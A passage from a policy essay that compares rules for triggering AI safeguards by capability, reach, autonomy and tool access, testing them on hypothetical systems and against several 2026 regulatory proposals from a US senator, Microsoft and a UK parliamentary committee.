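Someone still has to attach duties to the grades, and the grades interact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent's efficacy is contained, its capabilities are limited and it is reliably aligned, which is a judgement about several properties at once. Their profile also omits the number of users, so ChatGPT-3.5 would have the same four grades with ten users as with a hundred million.

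### A separate trigger for each duty

A regulator could set a separate threshold for each safeguard. Suppose a capability score of 4 triggers weight protection, a breadth score of 4 triggers bias monitoring, an autonomy score of 3 triggers human approval, and a tools score of 3 triggers permission limits.

| System | Weight protection | Human approval | Permission limits | Bias monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
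| Lab model (4,1,1,1) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mass chatbot (2,1,4,1) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Plant agent (2,3,1,4) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Office assistant (3,3,3,3) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public agent (4,4,4,4) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This looks right for all five, and it lets the law give each duty to whoever can carry it out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes something similar for cybersecurity, with requirements for developers, services that host models, companies that deploy them, and users, each responsible for the systems they control.

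Problems arise when a danger depends on more than one dimension. The sealed researcher (4,4,1,1) would need human approval for its actions, although it has no outside tools and its actions can't affect anything. The expert chatbot (4,1,3,1) would get only weight protection, which wouldn't stop a paying customer from getting its help with a weapon. That danger requires filters and customer checks, and the rule for when they apply has to include both capability and access.

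Safeguards can also replace each other. If the plant agent can't open valves, an engineer has little reason to approve its suggestions one by one. Separate triggers would still require both measures, unless the law allowed a company to choose. Requiring both is probably wise for a chemical plant, because the engineer may approve suggestions without reading them, but it would be excessive for an agent that edits a shared calendar.

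### Combining within pathways, then taking the worst

Under a two-step rule for these combinations, the regulator first sets a level for each pathway by combining only the dimensions that belong to it. The highest level then becomes the system's overall tier.

The levels need a common meaning, or comparing them makes no sense. Suppose level 1 stands for expected harm below €1 million a year, level 2 for €1–10 million, level 3 for €10–100 million and level 4 for anything higher. The four pathways could then have these rules:

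| Pathway | Level |
|---|---|
| Theft | 3 if capability is 4, 2 if capability is 3, otherwise 1 |
| Misuse | The capability score if breadth is at least 2, otherwise 1 |
| Agent harm | The lower of the autonomy and tool scores |
| Slow influence | 2 if breadth is 4, otherwise 1 |

The list includes theft because leaving it out was the reason to doubt the lab model's earlier result. Theft gets a lower level than misuse because a thief first has to succeed. Slow influence goes no higher than level 2 because the evidence points to small effects, even across a large public. Someone more worried about manipulation would set it higher.

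| System | Theft | Misuse | Agent harm | Slow influence | Overall tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mass chatbot | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Plant agent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Office assistant | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Public agent | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The any-one rule put the chatbot in the top tier and the office assistant below it. Here the office assistant ranks above the chatbot, which fits what each system could do. The voice remote (1,1,3,4) falls to Tier 1 because a person confirms every command.

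Taking the highest level loses some information, since the expected harms across pathways should be added. But the total can be at most one level above the highest, because four pathways add up to at most four times the largest expected harm and each level covers a tenfold range.

More is lost if the overall tier then decides everything. The lab model, the plant agent and the office assistant are all in Tier 3 for different reasons, and giving them identical duties would bring back the original problem. The overall tier should therefore set only the shared duties, such as how often an inspector visits, while the pathway levels set the safeguards. At the building firm, write access raises agent harm from level 2 to level 3, which also raises the overall tier. The assistant then needs more frequent inspections and tighter controls on its actions, but the model's weights don't need stronger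 protection.

In its present form, the rule wrongly puts the warehouse agent (1,4,1,4) in Tier 4, above the plant agent, because it works with even less supervision, although a runaway forklift is much less dangerous than a chemical leak. The tool score records how much control an agent has but not what it controls, so the regulator would also have to grade the worst accident each setting allows. This is one reason the EU's lists of uses are still helpful.

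### What the two-step rule costs

More pathways mean more tests. The five systems and four pathways make 20 pairs to assess. User counts and permission settings settle seven of them without any model testing. For example, the chatbot doesn't need to be tested with tools it doesn't have. That leaves 13 pairs to test, and each new pathway adds five more to assess.

Separate tiers also give companies more to dispute. A single score with four tiers has three boundaries, while four pathways with four levels each could have up to twelve, and a company has a reason to challenge any boundary that raises its duties. However, a company that loses an argument over one pathway still keeps its results on the others.

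The hardest part is setting the common scale, because someone has to decide what chance of a biological attack is as serious as a given amount of damage from faulty agents, and no experiment will settle that. Adding up scores requires the same decision but hides it in the weights. The two-step rule makes the decision visible, which is better for accountability but will probably cause more arguments. If regulators can't agree on the comparison, they could drop the overall tier and keep the pathway levels.

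### A common hazard scale

American proposals in late 2026 included both single-tier and separate-tier approaches. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, issued it on 17 November, according to Targeted News Service.

The levels would measure how dangerous a model is in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set the levels, test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models and check whether each model's safeguards match its level.

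Kelly based the scale on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. A single scale suits each of these systems because its safeguards share one aim. A biology laboratory at a higher level adds airlocks, filters or protective suits, all to keep a microbe from getting out. The nuclear categories reflect how far the damage from a release could spread. AI dangers have less in common. Customer checks can stop a terrorist from getting help with a weapon, but they don't stop a model that escapes its developer's control.

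Biosafety levels also depend on the work being done. Laboratories usually handle patients' samples containing HIV at level 2, but large or concentrated quantities of the virus at level 3. The AI equivalent would be a level that changes with a model's tools and autonomy, whereas Kelly's plan describes levels for models.

Anthropic's first policy, which an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, used the same analogy. Its "AI safety levels" were loosely based on the biosafety levels, and each required stricter measures than the last. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* objected that such levels are hard to define, turn into indicators and measure consistently across observers. Anthropic's current policy has separate safeguards for each danger.

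Kelly's plan would leave those problems to the agencies, along with the rule for combining levels. Suppose a model is at level 4 for cyber-attacks and level 2 for the other two dangers. Its overall level would be 4 if the agencies used the highest level and 3 if they rounded the average, or it could keep three separate levels. The plan doesn't specify which approach to take, which indicators to use, or how advanced a company's models must be before examiners move in. It also doesn't take reach into account, and Kelly would keep the examiners out of content moderation, so the plan wouldn't address the mass chatbot's bias.

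### Mandatory tests at the frontier

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, comes closer to separate triggers. Its best-known demand is that governments test models at the "true frontier" before release, and that the law make this mandatory. The other duties begin at different points:

| Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|
| A model at the true frontier | Government testing before release |
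| AI that carries out AI research with growing autonomy | Stronger safeguards and limits, in steps |
| A customer seeking frontier-scale computing or high-risk capabilities | Checks on who the customer is and who controls the access |
| Any agent | Its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task needs |
| A high-consequence system | An outside safety brake that can pause, isolate or shut it down |

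Capability, autonomy and tool access therefore each lead to a suitable safeguard. The plant agent is far less capable than frontier models, but it would need limited permissions and probably a safety brake. The government would test the lab model only when its developer wanted to release it, which is late because someone could steal the model before then.

The executive summary gives no cut-off for "true frontier" or "high-consequence". It describes frontier-defining models as ones whose capabilities may be new and whose risks are less well understood. The testing trigger therefore depends on how a model compares with others, like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, so the mandatory test might not cover an equally dangerous model released after the frontier has moved on. Microsoft expects powerful capabilities to spread beyond the frontier and wants governments and industry to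 strengthen likely targets before they do. That is sensible, but adding a fixed capability threshold to the moving one would mean the later models were tested too.

Microsoft's triggers don't include the number of users either. Under both American plans, few or no duties would apply to a chatbot with a hundred million users and modest abilities.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, takes a third approach and organises its recommendations by what the government can't yet do. It lists ten gaps, including controls on internal deployment, the power to stop a system, and stronger safeguards for irreversible release. Irreversible release deserves its own trigger because, under the two-step rule, publishing the lab model's weights would raise misuse from level 1 to level 4 at once, and no later safeguard could lower it.
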